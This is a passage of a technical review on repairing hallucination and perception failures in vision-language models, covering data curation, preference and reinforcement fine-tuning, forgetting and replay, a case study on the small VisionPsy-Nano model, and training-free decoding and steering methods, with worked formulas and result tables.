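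The ratio of positive to negative questions in the training data affects accuracy on both types. A model trained only on positive examples got fewer than 10% of the negative test questions right, and one trained only on negative examples got 10% of the positive ones right. When trained on equal numbers of each, the model got 92% of the positive questions and at least 80% of the negative ones right.

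The new data can also make answers less informative. Yu and colleagues found that training on LRV-Instruction reduced hallucinations but made descriptions less varied. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues limited the dataset's answers to 30 words.

Training on questions whose answer is "no" doesn't necessarily teach a model to understand the word "no" in a question or caption. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) presents NegBench, which tests how well CLIP and similar encoders understand negation. In one task, the encoder must choose the right caption for an image from four that differ in what they affirm or deny. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption affirmed something and 3% of the time when it only denied something.

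The team then built training captions with negation from about ten million web pairs. A language model proposed objects that would fit each scene but weren't mentioned, a detector checked that they were absent, and the language model wrote them into captions. As a control, the team fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions of the same pictures. "Retrieval" is the share of searches that find the right picture among the top five:

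| Fine-tuning data | Four-choice test | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Original captions | 34.7% | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| Captions with negation | 47.3% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Captions with negation and four-choice sets | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.9% |

Training on captions with negation raised the four-choice score by 12.6 points over the control while barely reducing ordinary retrieval performance. But each picture had three new captions, so the amount of text differed from the control's. Adding sets of one right and three wrong captions raised the score further but made both kinds of retrieval worse. That version also changed the training objective, so the data alone may not explain these results.

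An encoder's improvement may not carry over to a model that writes answers. Such models also struggle with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that performance fell sharply when the questions contained negation. As models grew, performance first got worse and then improved.

### Adding pairs that differ in one detail

A model can't rely on a language prior when two pictures differ only in the object it is asked about. If one kitchen has a kettle and an otherwise identical one doesn't, a model that always expects a kettle will be wrong about one of them. Alhamoud and colleagues generated 10,000 such pairs and checked them with a detector, but used them for testing, not training.

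HalluciDoctor inserts frequently hallucinated objects into pictures of scenes where they are rare but plausible, then adds the altered pictures to the training data. Suppose models tend to invent cars because cars usually appear with roads. The method gives every other object a score that in most cases reduces to m/n, where m is the number of times the object appears with a road and n is the number of times it appears with a car. If benches appear with roads 400 times and with cars 50 times, they score 8. If fridges appear with roads twice and with cars once, they score 2. So the method would add a car to a scene with a bench before adding one to a scene with a fridge.

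With these pictures added to the corrected data, the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that named an absent object fell from 19.6% to 16.6%. The extra pictures also made the training set larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

Edited pictures take a lot of work to make and check. A model trained on them may also learn to recognise traces of editing, like the probe on the five-legged animals, unless the ordinary picture in each pair is edited too, in some irrelevant way.

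### Removing harmful material

Developers usually remove harmful material during general data cleaning. Wiedmann and colleagues did so for FineVision. Wang and colleagues scanned their synthetic captions with Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, but a text scanner misses any harm that depends on the picture.

Harmful items are rare, so even a good filter removes mostly harmless ones. In a collection of 24 million items, of which 0.1% are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would remove 22,800 harmful items and about 480,000 harmless ones. If the harmless ones are mostly kitchen knives, medical photographs and warning signs, the model is trained on fewer examples of hazards it should recognise. After filtering, developers should therefore test whether the model recognises hazards and whether it refuses harmless requests, as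 well as whether it complies with harmful ones.

### Combining the operations

In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI tested a combination of filtering, removal of duplicates, rebalancing and synthetic examples. It trained models on the original and the curated data, keeping the design and the budget of 25 billion tokens the same. For the 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on 20 public benchmarks rose from 53.8% to 65.5%. On nine benchmarks that hadn't influenced the curation, it rose from 52.2% to 59.4%.

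The gains on the company's own test suite were very uneven:

| Ability | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Locating a described object | 57.1 |
| Charts | 11.9 |
| Documents | 9.6 |
| Text in scenes | 6.7 |
| Diagrams and tables | 6.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 4.3 |
| Counting | 2.5 |
| Mathematics and logic | 2.3 |
| General questions | 1.6 |

Better data clearly helped, but it did little for counting, one of the most persistent failures. Because the curation combined several operations, it is unclear from the results which one produced each gain. The models also had no later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and such training might shrink the differences.

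The evidence on invented details is weaker. The model trained on the original data gave the familiar answer "10:10" when asked about a clock in a kite-flying scene that had no clock. The model trained on the curated data did better on that question, but across 15 questions about absent details it won seven comparisons, lost four and tied four.

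## Fine-tuning on the failures found

Correcting the original training data only helps if someone retrains the model on it. Many developers instead start with a finished model and a list of its failures. Targeted fine-tuning continues the model's training on those failures or similar cases, as Sagar and colleagues did after their search. The developer has to choose a training method, which parts of the model to change, and how much old data to mix in. A poor choice can fix the listed failures but damage abilities the developer didn't test.

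### Three ways to train on a failure

A model might keep mentioning a kettle when it describes kitchens that don't have one. Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct description of each picture, but works even if the model never produces one itself. Preference training needs the faulty description as well. Reinforcement learning uses a reliable scorer instead of written descriptions, but it works only if the model already leaves the kettle out sometimes.

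### Preference pairs

In direct preference optimization (DPO), let x be the picture and the request, y₊ the preferred caption and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training assigns them probabilities π(y₊ | x) and π(y₋ | x), and a frozen copy from before training assigns π₀(y₊ | x) and π₀(y₋ | x). The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

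where σ is the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a change in probability counts.

Take a picture of a bare stove and these two captions:

- Preferred: "A kitchen with an empty stove."
- Rejected: "A kitchen with a kettle on the stove."

Suppose the original model gives the preferred caption a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10, so it favours the kettle caption. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Training then moves the log-probabilities to −11 and −13. The preferred caption gains 1 and the rejected one loses 3, so the bracket is 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.13.

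The bracket depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had moved to −13 and −15, it would still be 4, even though the correct caption would have become less likely. Some developers therefore add a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

Early preference training for vision-language models compared whole responses. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers chose the better of two responses, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. But a long response can have several errors, and their choice doesn't show which words were wrong.

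In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the wrong segments of a model's responses, then paired each original response with its corrected version. They collected 1,400 pairs, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections per response. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

They trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a response with

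(1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens]

where p is the probability of each token, N = unchanged tokens + γ × corrected tokens, and γ = 5. If 4 of a response's 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the weight rises from 6% to 20/80 = 25%.

On a test of detailed descriptions, the share of responses that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People also checked 146 responses for all kinds of hallucination, and the number with at least one fell from 109 (74.7%) to 81 (55.5%). Half of that drop came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on questions with human-written answers, which alone reduced the number to 95. Training on the corrections with standard DPO reduced it to 84, so the extra weight made a difference of only three responses.

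The corrections seem to help more than the weighting. A model trained on 200 of them hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many whole-answer comparisons. On a separate test of helpfulness, the score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1 after fine-tuning, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

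An influential early comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), favoured reinforcement learning over supervised training. It trained models on a card game and a street-navigation task under one set of rules, then tested them under another. In the versions with images, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rules from 11.2% to 14.2% in the card game and from 35.7% to 45.0% in navigation. Supervised training mostly taught the models the rules used in training.

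Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, trace much of this advantage to the examples each method learns from. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt on which every attempt fails, so it effectively skips the hardest examples, while supervised fine-tuning trains on all of them. To test this, they had the model answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal numbers of each kind, using supervised training, and measured how often it named the object in a picture correctly:

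| Training examples | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Photographs that mislead classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on hard examples improved the model on the kind of picture it was trained on but made it much worse on other kinds. When Lu and colleagues removed only the hard examples from the full training set, supervised training averaged 62.1% on four tests with unfamiliar material, compared with 57.6% for supervised training on the full set and 59.5% for GRPO. Even a 5% share of hard examples lowered the score on artistic renditions by 3.7 points.

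This is a warning for anyone who trains on failures, because many failures are questions that the model always gets wrong. The size of the effect depends on the task. When the task was locating described objects, training on hard examples changed the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on unfamiliar material by only about a point or less. Some of the hard pictures may also have had wrong or ambiguous labels, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched a single word exactly. A developer can sample the model several times on each failure and include plenty of cases that it sometimes gets right in the training data.

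Leaving out the hard cases doesn't fix them, though. *ViSurf* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to outline objects from descriptions, some of which described objects that weren't in the image. Reinforcement learning produced the best outlines overall, but the model never recognised that an object was absent. It had done so in only 1.8% of those cases before training, so it had almost no successful attempts to learn from. With supervised training, it recognised absent objects in only 3.3% of cases.

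Their remedy adds the reference answer to the group of attempts that GRPO compares. If eight attempts get a reward of 0 and the reference gets 1, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.31. The reference then has an advantage of about +2.83 and each failed attempt about −0.35, so the model can learn from the question.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning improves vision is mixed. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), which counts DPO as reinforcement learning, gave two models the same supervised training, then trained one further with DPO and the other with more supervised training. The DPO model did better. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a study of geometry problems, every training method except supervised training on images and text improved how well models read diagrams. Supervised training on text alone also helped,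 partly because the models learned to go back and correct their first reading.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning helps more where reasoning is the bottleneck and less where a model has more room to improve its perception. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that vision doesn't improve steadily across training stages, even when benchmark scores do. Developers trying to fix miscounting should therefore test counting separately from the reasoning that follows it.

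### Which parts of the model to train

Each layer of the language model has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward network detects patterns with two matrices, called gate and up, and writes the result back with a third, called down:

output = W_down × (φ(W_gate × x) ⊙ (W_up × x))

Here x is the token's vector, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

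Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, compared the effects of training different components. They taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in sequence, without mixing in old data: naming bird species, counting, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time. The table shows the average gain on each skill just after training on it, and the change on eight general benchmarks after all five, both in points:

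| Parts trained | Gain on the new skills | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward networks only | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward networks, except the down matrices | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Freezing the down-projection matrices preserved nearly all the learning and prevented most of the damage. Training only the attention layers produced somewhat less learning but did the least damage. The broad pattern held in two other models, though the size of the losses varied. Training only the attention layers raised Qwen2.5-VL's general score by 0.6 points but lowered LLaVA-NeXT's by 7.7.

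Much of the apparent forgetting was a change in the form of the model's answers. After its feed-forward networks were trained on counting, the model began writing captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." Its performance on the general benchmarks worsened as number words became more likely in ordinary captions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Later training on a different skill restored some of the lost performance. A repair set in which every answer is a number or "no" could therefore harm the model through its format alone, so developers should vary the form of the answers.

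The cause of the failure still limits the choice of which part to train. If the encoder loses the detail, the developer may have to train it despite the damage shown in the table.

### Mixing in old data

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones. In text models, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) both found that replay greatly reduced forgetting. The second paper also found that replay can't remove all forgetting, because a model has limited capacity. The remaining forgetting matters most for small models.

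The variety of the replayed data is as important as the quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) taught models facts from biographies and found that replaying even a small share of old data helped. The same amount of replay protected more knowledge when it covered more people. For a vision-language model, this suggests replaying a few examples from each of many tasks and image types.

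Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised training, as *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, because the model learns from its own attempts, which are close to what it already does. Supervised training on similar attempts also reduces forgetting.

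But reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for replay. *Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting rises sharply when successive tasks are very different. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found clear losses of general knowledge in vision-language models trained to reason. Replaying general data and adjusting the weight of each training objective prevented these losses.

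### A full repair: VisionPsy-Nano

In September 2026, Tether AI Research published *VisionPsy-Nano*, which takes one model from diagnosis to repair. The starting point was nanoVLM, an open model with 460 million parameters, small enough for a phone. The team trained it in five stages and measured its average score on 17 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| After this stage | Average score |
|---|---|
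| Original model | 54.9 |
| Broad supervised training | 60.0 |
| Supervised training on abilities needed on phones | 61.3 |
| Six specialists trained on failures, then merged | 62.3 |
| Preference training | 62.3 |

The team searched for failures after the second stage, so it didn't waste effort on weaknesses that ordinary training would fix. The search had two parts. In passive mining, the model answered every question in the existing training data, and the team kept clear failures whose reference answers were reliable.

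The other part was a loop in which a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted as teacher and nanoVLM as student. The team gave the teacher a catalogue of 13 suspected weaknesses, and each round had five steps:

1. A program picks 21 images, favouring data sources on which the student has recently failed but leaving some room for exploration.
2. The teacher writes up to four questions per image that target weaknesses in the catalogue.
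3. The student answers them.
4. The teacher grades the answers with the image in view.
5. The teacher reads the 40 most recent failures and rewrites the catalogue.

Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% wrong or partly wrong. The questions targeted known weaknesses, so this isn't an ordinary failure rate. The catalogue became more specific as the loop ran. For example, a general entry about misread numbers came to include the student reading "35%" as "39" and a price of "S$6" as "56".

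The teacher also added 24 new weaknesses to the list of suspected ones, among them invented text, confusion between table headers and data, and gibberish in simple arithmetic. All 24 had appeared by round 51, and another 10,872 graded answers revealed no more. The student may have had no other distinct weaknesses, or the teacher may have failed to find them. The teacher sent no targeted questions about geometry and multi-step mathematics, one of the originally suspected weaknesses, and the finished model still fails on such problems.

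### Repair data and six specialists

The team made repair data from each mined failure, keeping its trusted answer fixed. The teacher wrote reasoning that led from the image to that answer, or reworded the question without changing the answer. It could also write a harder question if the image fully determined the answer. The teacher then answered every item several times without seeing the answer, and the team discarded items where its attempts disagreed. This check catches inconsistent errors but misses those the teacher repeats, such as misreading a dial the same way each time.

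The team grouped the weaknesses by ability and trained one specialist for each of six groups. This stage used 1.73 million new examples and 2 million replayed ones. About 60% of the new examples came from existing public datasets that matched the weaknesses.

The training objective gave each token a weight based on p, the probability that the model already assigned to it:

weight ∝ p × max(0, logit(0.87) − logit(p)), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

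A token with p = 0.9 gets no weight because the model already predicts it well. The weight is 0.95 at p = 0.5 and only 0.06 at p = 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on tokens of medium difficulty, much as Lu and colleagues recommend for whole examples.

A phone can't hold six specialists, so the team merged them into one model of the original size using a method called TIES. For each specialist, it subtracts the parameters of the shared starting model, which leaves a list of changes. It then works through three steps:

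1. Keep the largest 20% of each specialist's changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, and add a scaled version of the result to the starting model.

Suppose three specialists change a parameter by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2, and the other three leave it at zero. A plain average gives 0.5/6 ≈ 0.08, so the useful change nearly disappears. Because the sum is positive, TIES drops the −0.2 and averages the other two changes to get 0.35.

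### How much the repair added

The team's controls make it possible to separate the effect of choosing failures from the effect of further training. The scores below are averages for four groups of benchmarks:

| Model | Document reading | Perception | Reasoning and knowledge | Instructions and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Best specialist on random data of the same size | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
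| Best specialist on failure-guided data | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 72.1 | 61.8 | 52.2 | 65.1 |
| TIES merge | 73.4 | 61.5 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

Failure-guided data raised document-reading scores by 1.6 points, while the same amount of random data lowered them by 0.6, which is good evidence that the choice of data helped with documents. Scores in the other three areas barely changed, so there is little evidence that it helped with anything else. Some of the document gain may also come from familiar question types, because the repair data included examples from ChartQA and TextVQA, two of the five document benchmarks. Before the first stage, the team had removed training images that matched benchmark images, so any such gain would come more from practice with the format than from memorised answers.

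Merging the specialists added 0.9 points on documents and 0.6 on reasoning over the best single specialist, but lost 0.4 on perception. Broad training contributed 5.1 of the 7.4 points gained overall, while the specialists and the merge together contributed 1.0. A developer whose model has had little general training should probably start with broad training.

Replay had a much larger effect than the choice of failures. The team tested it in the second stage by training on the new data alone:

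| Model | Document reading | Perception | Reasoning and knowledge | Instructions and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 71.3 | 60.9 | 52.7 | 51.5 |
| New data only | 61.8 | 54.1 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Full second stage, with old data | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |

Without replay of old data, every untargeted area lost 5 to 10 points. Even the targeted area (instructions and reliability) improved less than it did with replay.

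### Endless repetition

Most answers in the 17 benchmarks are short, so the benchmarks can't show whether a model gets stuck in a loop. The team tested this separately with 395 prompts that require long answers. The original model looped on 4 of them. After the supervised stages and the merge, it looped on 17 prompts, although its benchmark average had risen by more than seven points.

Supervised training only shows the model good text, so it doesn't directly discourage loops that the model starts by itself. The broad training also used short final answers with the reasoning removed, so the model may have had little practice at finishing long answers. The team reports no count for any model between the original and the merged one, so the results don't show which stage caused the problem.

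The model often looped on one attempt at a prompt and finished cleanly on another, so the two attempts could serve as a preference pair. The team trained the model on a mixture of 29,830 such pairs and replayed examples. The loss combined DPO, a supervised term for the preferred answer, and a term that scores each answer separately. After training, the model looped on 1 of 395 prompts, and its benchmark average stayed at 62.3.

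These counts are small. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.3–2.6% for the original model, 2.5–6.8% after merging and 0–1.4% after preference training. The rise and the later fall are both clear, but the final model isn't clearly better than the original. In a second version that uses fewer visual tokens, loops fell from 6 to 2, which could be chance. The same rules for detecting repetition selected the training pairs and scored the test, so any kind of loop they miss would have gone undetected in both.

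A final round of training on harmful requests raised the pass rate in seven of eight categories, for example from 44% to 67% for illegal activity. The test used 288 adversarial requests and counted a safe refusal as a pass. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so these results need a matching test on harmless requests.

All of this evidence comes from one small base model, and larger models may respond differently. The process also depends heavily on the teacher, which looked for the failures, wrote much of the repair data and checked it. Any mistake the teacher can't recognise will be missing from the catalogue and may appear in the repair data. The teacher also graded answers on eight of the 17 benchmarks, but two other judges gave the final model almost the same lead over its closest competitor.

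### Repair without a teacher

In *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the target model design its own harder examples. The model starts with a picture, a question and a known answer. It describes the picture, identifies the details that determine the answer and rewrites the rest of the description to make the question harder, for example by adding similar objects or partly hiding the important one. An image generator then draws the new scene.

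The method keeps the new picture only if it passes three tests:

- The model answers the question wrongly from the new picture.
- It answers correctly from the new description alone, so the description still contains the answer.
- It answers correctly from the new picture in at least one of 16 random attempts, which suggests that the picture still contains the answer.

The third test also removes questions that the model never gets right, the kind that caused the damage in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But it is a weak check on whether the picture is usable, because a model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Using GPT-5.4 as a judge, Jiang and colleagues found that the test raised the share of usable pictures from about 50% to just over 65%. Up to a third of the examples may therefore teach an answer that the picture doesn't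 support.

A stricter threshold isn't an easy solution, because requiring two right answers out of 16 instead of one removed more than half of the usable pictures for Qwen3-VL-2B. A person or a stronger model could check the pictures instead, but the method aims to avoid such outside help.

Training still improved the average on six benchmarks. The control used the same number of new pictures, drawn from descriptions that the model hadn't tried to make harder:

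| Model | Original examples only | With ordinary new pictures | With harder new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 70.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 |

Fine-tuning on pictures that targeted failures raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points more than fine-tuning on ordinary pictures. The gain is small, but it appeared in three model families, whereas *VisionPsy-Nano* tested only one. Results varied across benchmarks and models. Most of LLaVA's improvement over the original examples came from a single benchmark, where its score rose from 56.7 to 63.7. Qwen's score on the same benchmark fell by a point.

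## Correcting or catching errors while the model runs

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, and many people can only use a model through a company's interface. Others can't afford to train one. They can still change what goes into the model, how it chooses its words or what happens to its answer. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works on such methods and their background, and sorted the methods by what they change:

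- **The input:** add evidence, such as a search result, to the prompt.
- **Token scores:** adjust the probabilities from which the model picks its next token.
- **Internal states:** alter the vectors inside the model as it runs.
- **Finished claims:** check a draft and revise it.
- **The decision to answer:** withhold answers that are probably wrong.

Changing token scores or internal states requires access to the model's internals, while the other methods can work through an ordinary interface. Only 21 of the works deal mainly with vision-language models.

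### Contrastive decoding

If a model mentions a kettle because kitchens usually have one, it should be just as likely to mention it when the picture is unreadable. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method from 2023, is based on this idea. At each step the model makes two predictions, one from the picture v and one from a copy v′ covered in noise. With q as the question and the answer so far, the new score of a token w is

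score(w) = (1 + α) × log p(w | v, q) − α × log p(w | v′, q)

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. In that case a token's new probability is proportional to p²/p′, where p is its probability with the real picture and p′ its probability with the noisy one.

Suppose a picture shows a pan on a stove, and the model has written "On the stove is a":

| Next word | p, real picture | p′, noisy picture | p²/p′ | New probability |
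|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% |
| pan | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 80% |

The model would have preferred "kettle", but the correction makes "pan" four times as likely.

The formula can also promote absurd words. If "zebra" has a probability of 0.001 with the real picture and 0.000001 with the noisy one, its p²/p′ is 1, which puts it ahead of "kettle". VCD's plausibility rule therefore excludes any word whose probability with the real picture is below β times that of the most likely word. With the usual β of 0.1, the cut-off here is 0.06, which excludes "zebra".

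Contrastive decoding can make an error worse when it comes from the picture. If the model mistakes a shiny pan for a kettle, adding noise to the picture hides the misleading shape. With the noisy picture, the model might then give "pan" and "kettle" a probability of 50% each, and the correction would raise the probability of "kettle" from 60% to 69%.

### The disputed gains on POPE

VCD became popular partly because it improved scores on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in a picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls these improvements "highly misleading". A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), concludes that the higher scores reflect a change in how the model picks tokens and are not evidence of fewer hallucinations.

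The plausibility rule alone can produce such a gain. Suppose the model is asked whether a picture with no kettle contains one, and it gives "no" a probability of 0.92 and "yes" 0.08. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it will be wrong 8% of the time. The rule excludes every token below 0.092, which removes "yes" and makes the model always right without any contribution from the noisy picture. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the same result without a second prediction.

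If a model answers "yes" too often, any change that makes "no" more likely may also raise its POPE score, even if the change is unrelated to the picture.

For these reasons, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* recommends comparing each such method with greedy decoding and with controls that lack its structure. Many published comparisons don't do this. For instance, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports large POPE gains over VCD and regular decoding, but it samples answers at random after applying the correction, with β at 0.1. Some of its gain over regular decoding could therefore come from the plausibility rule.

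### Adjusting attention

Other methods change which tokens the model uses. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to reason gave less attention to visual tokens than the original and hallucinated more. This fits the idea that too little attention to the image causes errors, but doesn't prove it.

OPERA, a 2024 method, is designed for cases where a model puts too much attention on a few earlier words of its answer. It tracks several candidate answers at once and lowers the scores of those that depend heavily on such words. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back and chooses a different word.

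Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, instead try to increase the use of the picture. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives more attention to visual tokens when a user asks for a caption than when the user asks another question. The attention in each layer is split among parallel units called heads, and CAST adjusts some of them:

1. Run the model on 1,000 questions about pictures, then run it on the same pictures with a request for a caption.
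2. For each head, train a classifier to tell from the head's output which kind of request the model received. Keep the heads with the most accurate classifiers, about 100 of them.
3. For each of these heads, average the difference between its outputs for captions and for other questions.
4. When the model runs, add a multiple of this difference to the head's output.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CAST raised accuracy from 83.3% to 89.9% on POPE's random variant and from 79.0% to 84.3% on its adversarial variant. OPERA reached 89.2% and 81.2%. CAST reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 34.6%, and the captions mentioned slightly more of the real objects. It added almost no time per token, whereas VCD took 2.7 times as long as the plain model.

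Li and colleagues chose the correction strength and the number of heads by testing values on POPE itself, which probably inflates the POPE scores. The caption results for LLaVA don't have this problem, but those for a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, are uninformative because its captions were only about five tokens long.

### Steering internal activations

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal vectors. If h is the vector for a token at some layer, the model continues with

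h′ = h + α × d

where d is the direction and α the strength. To find d, developers can compare the model's vectors for intact pictures with those for damaged ones.

The difference between the two sets of vectors can include more than hallucination. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that VTI, an older steering method, made the token that ends the answer more competitive at every step. The model stopped earlier, so it had fewer chances to invent an object. Another method, Nullu, kept captions about the same length but shifted the model towards rarer words.

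MESA is meant to isolate the part of the difference that causes hallucinations. It trains a small network to disturb the visual tokens so that the model's predictions resemble its predictions for damaged pictures. A second training objective keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. The difference between the undisturbed and disturbed vectors then gives d. The vision-language model's weights don't change.

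These are the results for captions:

| Model | Captions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with VTI | 40.7% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with MESA | 31.0% | 75.8% | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 38.7% | 72.7% | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL with VTI | 31.4% | 72.3% | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL with MESA | 29.0% | 72.7% | 83.7 |

The Qwen-VL result is the more convincing one for MESA, because hallucinations fell without the responses getting shorter or mentioning fewer real objects. The strength α still matters, since LLaVA mentioned far fewer of the real objects at 1.6 than at the 1.4 used here. Both models date from 2023.

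Comparisons between papers on these methods need care. The CAST and MESA studies report POPE accuracies for LLaVA with VCD that match to two decimal places, but their accuracies for the plain model differ by 1.3 to 3.4 points. As a result, VCD seems to add 1.9 points on the adversarial variant in one study and 5.3 in the other. At least one of the studies probably reused published figures instead of running VCD again.

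### Fewer inventions or fewer objects?

A caption can score better on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention absent objects, just by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose a photo shows a kitchen with a stove, a pan, a sink, a window, a clock and a chair, and a model names all six but adds a kettle that isn't there. One of the seven objects named is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 14%, and the caption counts as a failure under CHAIRₛ. If the model stops after the stove, pan, sink and window, both scores fall to zero, even though it is no better at recognizing objects. Its recall, the share of real objects that it mentions, falls from 100% to 67%.

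Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, checked how often this happens. They tested six methods on three models with 7 billion parameters, using two caption tests and MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the picture. VCD and M3ID are contrastive, AGLA and CAAC adjust attention, and CEI and AFTER change internal states. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

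| Method | Captions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned | Tokens per caption | MMStar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 79.6% | 88.1 | 32.8% |
| VCD | 53.8% | 80.0% | 102.0 | 32.7% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 82.2% | 94.4 | 33.3% |
| AGLA | 55.2% | 78.2% | 101.3 | 31.3% |
| CAAC | 38.2% | 74.4% | 78.4 | 32.5% |
| CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% | 75.3 | 31.4% |
| AFTER | 39.6% | 76.5% | 96.6 | 32.4% |

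Every method that reduced hallucinations on this model also reduced the number of real objects mentioned. CEI had the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest recall. The finding is more credible because CEI and CAAC come from the same research group.

VCD and M3ID made hallucinations more common in all three models. Zhang and colleagues also found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate, from 48.8% to 56.3%. They used greedy decoding for the plain model but not for VCD, which could explain some of the rise but not all of it, because the plain model's rate was at most 52.8% when it sampled randomly.

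The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what each method trades away. For 100 pictures with five objects each, and counting each object once, the changes for LLaVA-1.5 would be:

| Method | Invented objects | Real objects mentioned | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEI | −33 | −55 | Fazli and colleagues |
| CAAC | −18 | −26 | Fazli and colleagues |
| VTI | −9 | −13 | Zhang and colleagues |
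| MESA | −24 | −10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CAST | −22 | +5 | Li and colleagues |

MESA and CAST look much better than the older methods here, but their figures come from their own developers, and the reassessment covered six other methods.

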